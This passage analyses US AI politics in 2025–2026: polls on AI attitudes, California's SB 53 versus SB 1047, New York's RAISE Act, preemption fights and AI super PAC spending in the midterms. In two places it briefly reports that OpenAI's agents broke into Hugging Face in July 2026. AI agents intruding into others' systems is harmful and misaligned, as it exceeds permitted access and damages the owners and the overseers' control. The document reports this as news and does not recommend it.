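By 2026 pollsters were asking about AI in many ways, and the results can look contradictory:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, April | Overall impression of AI | 53% favourable, 40% unfavourable |
| Echelon Insights, third quarter | The same | 53% favourable, 40% unfavourable |
| Cook Political Report, 37 swing districts | More concerned or more excited | 64% concerned, 31% excited |
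| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026) measured overall impressions of AI, and people who find a chatbot useful may say they like it. Echelon Insights got the same result later in the year, so opinion of the technology itself did not worsen between the two surveys. In the October poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, and fewer said it was good for society.

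The Cook Political Report, which analyses elections, published its poll before the November midterms. Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* reported that these voters also viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one. Cook's 64% is not directly comparable with Pew's 50%, because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and nearly four in ten chose that answer in 2025. Cook's two results add up to 95%, leaving little room for such an answer. Cook also polled voters in competitive districts rather than all adults.

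Wording matters even more for extinction. In a poll of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity". Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, ran the poll with Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Nationally, 33% of respondents to the ABC poll said there was a "high risk" of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 2% within a century could reasonably agree with the first statement and reject the second. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the ABC result is the better guide to how many Americans are seriously worried.

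### What Americans feared in October 2026

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October 2026, about four weeks after Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a high risk of each of these outcomes:

| Outcome | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
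|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| AI eliminating many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Hacking was the most common fear in the poll. Extinction, which many effective altruist donors were paying to prevent, came last, even though Sacks had blamed effective altruist donors for Americans' distrust of AI. The poll was taken three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but without an earlier poll that used the same question, it is impossible to tell how much the breach added to the fear of hacking.

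Few of the people worried about extinction could have been followers of effective altruism. Only 1–2% of adults knew of the movement in 2025, so even if all of them saw a high risk, they would make up at most two percentage points of the 33% who did. Even if awareness had risen to 5% by October 2026, people who knew of the movement would make up less than a sixth of that group.

Effective altruists may still have influenced public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about catastrophe make people more worried about it. Someone may have heard the 2023 statement on extinction without knowing that an EA-funded group organised it. But people who can't name the source of a warning are unlikely to dismiss it because of the source's reputation.

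Discontent with AI also has more familiar causes, such as job losses and data centres. Two-thirds of Americans thought there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 13% saw a big chance of it creating many new ones. About 66% opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country. In their own community, 72% opposed one, as did 58% of Republicans. People can object to a data centre's noise, electricity use or appearance without having a view on whether AI will escape human control.

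People under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This doesn't fit well with the idea that public concern comes from people who don't understand the technology.

Republicans were less worried about AI than Democrats, and 51% of Republicans thought it was good for society. Trump's "hoax" remark and the campaign against EA may have widened this gap, but the October poll alone can't show whether they did. Republicans also had reasons to defend an industry that a Republican president supported, and the gap may have existed before September.

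Although Trump wanted to leave the industry alone, 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 66% of all adults. Supporters of his Make America Great Again movement approved of his handling of AI by a wide margin, but other Republicans split almost evenly.

In April 2026, before the campaign, Americans were about equally likely to trust Democrats and Republicans on AI. By October, Democrats led by 26% to 19%, though about half of Americans still trusted neither party. Trump's approval had also fallen to a record low, so voters may have been turning against Republicans in general.

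## Laws, appointments and elections after the backlash

The legislators and governors who dealt with the groups behind SB 1047 could name them, even though most voters could not. If AI safety advocates had lost their policy access because of the backlash, the loss should be visible in the laws passed after September 2024, government appointments and elections. The advocates did better in state capitals than they had in 2024, though with weaker bills. In Washington, they mostly helped to stop things they opposed.

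### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The experts Newsom appointed after his veto published their final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The report endorsed no bill but recommended that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders evaluate their models.

Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 earlier that year as a short bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. In July he added safety rules for developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to add them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The table compares the final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's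 *SB 53* (2025), with the vetoed bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
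| Safety plan | Had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach, and the company must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
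| Models used only inside the company | Same tests and safeguards as for release | Regular summaries of the risks, sent confidentially to the state |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents |
| Data centres | Had to check large customers' identities | No requirement |
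| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

The largest concession was dropping the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53 a large developer writes its own rules, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for them. A company could set its threshold for calling a model dangerous so high that no model ever reached it. But it must follow the rules it publishes, and it can't make misleading statements about the risks.

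SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's but easier to impose. SB 1047 allowed fines only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue over a missing document or a broken promise before anyone gets hurt.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported injured, so the company may have had no duty to tell California. SB 1047 would have covered any unrequested behaviour that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, which fits the breach better.

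Wiener gave up some of this during the bill's passage. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that he proposed yearly independent audits from 2030 and then dropped them. He also replaced a duty to describe testing procedures "in specific detail" with a looser duty to explain the company's approach.

SB 53 reaches further than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 would have exempted a start-up that spent less than $100 million training a model above the computing threshold. SB 53 requires that start-up to publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, although the $1 million fines apply only to large developers.

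Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by their size and cost, yet he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold for computing power. A California Senate analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had both sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the SB 1047 sponsor that critics had attacked most, was not among them. Anthropic, which had only cautiously favoured SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing. Newsom had probably objected more to the contents of SB 1047 than to the people behind it.

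### New York and other states

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. But the law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final law while asking Congress for a national one.

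Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois legislators took up their own bill, SB 315. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had supported newly passed transparency laws in several states, but that "transparency alone is insufficient". It now wanted independent evaluation of the most dangerous models and a way for governments to slow or block their release. In 2024, it had asked Wiener to put less emphasis on enforcing rules before a catastrophe.

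### Attempts to override state laws

Technology investors who had lost in state capitals turned to Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

AI safety advocates had opposed the ban, but they could not have produced that majority alone. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described opposition based on children's safety, jobs and the right of states to make their own laws. Two politicians made arguments that did not depend on AI escaping human control. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said people wanted AI but also protection from abuse, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican in the House, defended the states' right to regulate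 AI.

The ban's supporters tried again that November, this time failing to attach it to the yearly defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, required the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and put some federal broadband money at risk for states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. But the order made passing new laws riskier for states that depended on the money.

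The White House also pressed individual legislators. Officials urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, to drop an AI transparency bill he had proposed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that Fiefia had campaigned against "tech oligarch" money and won his race for the state Senate.

At the federal level, the advocates had made few gains beyond these defensive ones. The AI Safety Institute no longer had "safety" in its name, Collin Burns had been its head for only days, and the June 2026 testing scheme was voluntary.

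In a White House accord on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised internal controls and outside auditors. Wiener had given up mandatory audits to get SB 53 passed, and the companies now offered audits voluntarily, with no law to enforce the promise. Anthropic signed four days after a court let the Pentagon keep it out of military contracts, so hostility to the company did not prevent it from working with other parts of the government.

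### Leading the Future and Public First

Both sides also tried to influence who won seats in the next Congress through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

**Leading the Future**, a super PAC network started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April 2026. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent over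 $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, which warned other politicians not to oppose the industry.

**Public First** launched a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal rules to replace them. Its main non-profit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

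Each network has a Democratic and a Republican arm, and both support some rules, such as protections for children. Preemption is one of their biggest differences, though even there they are not complete opposites, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Their advertisements often barely mentioned AI. In Texas, Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on one that promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

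### What Anthropic's money did to the charge of self-interest

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from using the first donation to influence federal elections, but disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Newspapers had assumed that the donation would pay for campaign advertisements, and Public First benefited from the misunderstanding because politicians thought it had more money for elections than it did.

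Even with the restriction, Anthropic's donation could allow Public First Action to spend more on elections. Tax rules are usually interpreted as requiring a non-profit of this kind to spend less than half of its money on campaigns. If Public First Action had only $40 million from other donors, it could spend just under $20 million on elections. With another $40 million from Anthropic for public education, it could spend almost all of the other donors' money on campaigns. The practical effect may have been modest, because donors could also avoid the limit by giving directly to a super PAC.

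Scripps News reported that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. The group announced that total three weeks before the July donation, so Anthropic's share was more likely about 40%. That is still a large share for one company to contribute to a campaign about its own regulation. Dario Amodei gave another $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) described a separate committee, funded by Anthropic's employees, that could give directly to candidates.

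When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, he could point to little besides its lobbying and essays. A year later he could also have pointed to $40 million in donations, which make the charge of self-interest more plausible but don't prove it. Anthropic also supports stricter export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. But the rules it wants would also apply to its own models and would let the government block their release, and a company interested only in profit would not obviously ask for that.

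Public First made its position worse by hiding other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had passed through the non-profit to the super PACs from donors Public First would not name. The donors it did name included Jan Leike of Anthropic and others linked to effective altruism. Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors, though it also funded a non-profit that did not. Passing anonymous donations through a non-profit is common in Washington, but a group that asks AI companies to be transparent has a hard time defending it.

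### Alex Bores's defeat

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. Josh Vlasto, who helped run the network, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

Leading the Future's advertisements to voters instead criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. The funders apparently thought that Manhattan Democrats would dislike Palantir more than effective altruism, which few of them would have known about.

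Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives these figures for outside spending:

| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Public First's Democratic arm | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
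| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people with links to EA and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Lasher won in June 2026 by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but its spending may not have caused his loss. Lasher had worked for Nadler and Hochul, and both endorsed him. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the attacks had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin's side had just lost, so he had a reason to look for encouragement, and Bores had also received more than $19 million of help. The attacks did bring Bores national press coverage that he would have struggled to get without them.

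Lasher's win was an odd result for an industry that wanted less regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a national pause on building data centres. In his victory speech, he promised not to take direction from the AI companies on either side.

Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days up to 30 June, and attributed the surge to anger at the attacks on candidates such as Bores. Leading the Future lost donors because of the fight. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit. In October the investor Ron Conway, who had lobbied against SB 1047, said he would not give to the network again. The same month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

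### The November 2026 results

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from official records that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
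| Total spending reported | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races of those it backed not yet called |
| Best-known winners | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel | Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta |
| Best-known defeat | Alex Bores | Darline Graham |

Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but that figure covers only House and Senate seats. It leaves out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

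Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway and eight who each have a 37.5% chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it can expect 38 winners from the first set and three from the second, or 41 out of 48. Another group backs 17 candidates in competitive races and wins ten. Its overall win rate is lower, but it won a larger share of the competitive races. Measuring influence would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money, which nobody can observe.

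Leading the Future did badly in close races. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive general election was Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her campaign, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported.

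Public First's victories were more closely connected to AI policy. Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was leaving. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Rutinel, who won a seat in Colorado, had helped write the state's 2024 AI law and made it central to his campaign. The law dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic risk. His victory shows that a record of regulating AI need not be a handicap, but it is weaker evidence of how voters see existential risk.

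Leading the Future paid for candidates' advertisements but could not be sure the winners would vote as its funders wanted. Byron Donalds, whom it had supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulations that the funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

The new members also need 60 votes in the Senate to pass most laws, and the president can veto what passes. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, cited this after the election as a reason to compromise. The 60-vote rule makes a strong federal safety law unlikely soon, but it also protects the state laws, because a federal law preempting them would normally need 60 votes too.

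### Technology money in California's legislature

California's state election results matter because the advocates have made most of their legislative progress in the states. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state races there, and almost all the Democrats they favoured won, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's*.

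In one Assembly district, Ada Briceño, a labour leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, was well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own polling. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. She lost in the primary, and Pulido later won the seat. In a Los Angeles Senate race, outside groups spent about $9 million for the moderate Sara Hernandez and $450,000 for her more progressive opponent.

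Money probably matters more in contests like these, where few voters know the candidates, than in a heavily reported race such as Bores's, but it did not always work. Jackie Elward, an Assembly candidate in Marin and Sonoma counties who wanted to halt anything related to AI, was leading when the results were reported despite heavy spending against her. Some Republicans backed by Meta and Google's committee also lost.

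Not all of these victories were defeats for AI safety. Meta's own committee openly sought legislators who would welcome AI innovation, but Larsen's Californian committee mainly opposed candidates allied with unions. Larsen had also helped pay for Bores's campaign and wanted California to stop building data centres until it had more rules on AI. AI safety groups will still need votes from legislators whom Meta and Google helped to elect, and Economic Security California Action, the progressive sponsor of both Wiener's bills, will have fewer natural allies.

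### Recovery, or anger at the industry?

Carson called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expected AI safety to become a test for candidates of both parties in the 2028 elections. The evidence for recovery is strongest for individual politicians. Wiener and Bores had been among the best-known legislators on AI safety. One was elected to Congress, and the other came within four points of winning his primary.

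In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler gave more credit to public anger at the technology industry. Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin campaigned against data centres and won. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Stan counted. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres.

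This explanation, combined with an ordinary swing against the president's party, better fits the pattern of defeats. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including some whom Public First had supported because they favoured safeguards. If voters had mainly been rewarding a position on AI safety, those candidates should have done better. Advocates gained from the anger, but they had not created it and could not control its next target.

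Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* had argued in the spring that the advocates still lacked a broad base. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. In a survey two years earlier, prominent AI safety experts had named insularity as one of the field's main mistakes. The article also said it had become hard to separate the public's view of AI safety from its view of EA. That is doubtful for the general public, few of whom have heard of EA, but more plausible in political circles. A former Biden official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil".

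As a remedy, it proposed campaigning on jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance as well as extinction. Many advocates had avoided this because they feared that legislators would deal with the familiar problems and drop the catastrophic ones. SB 53 is some evidence against that fear, because it deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk and a progressive economic group helped to get it passed.
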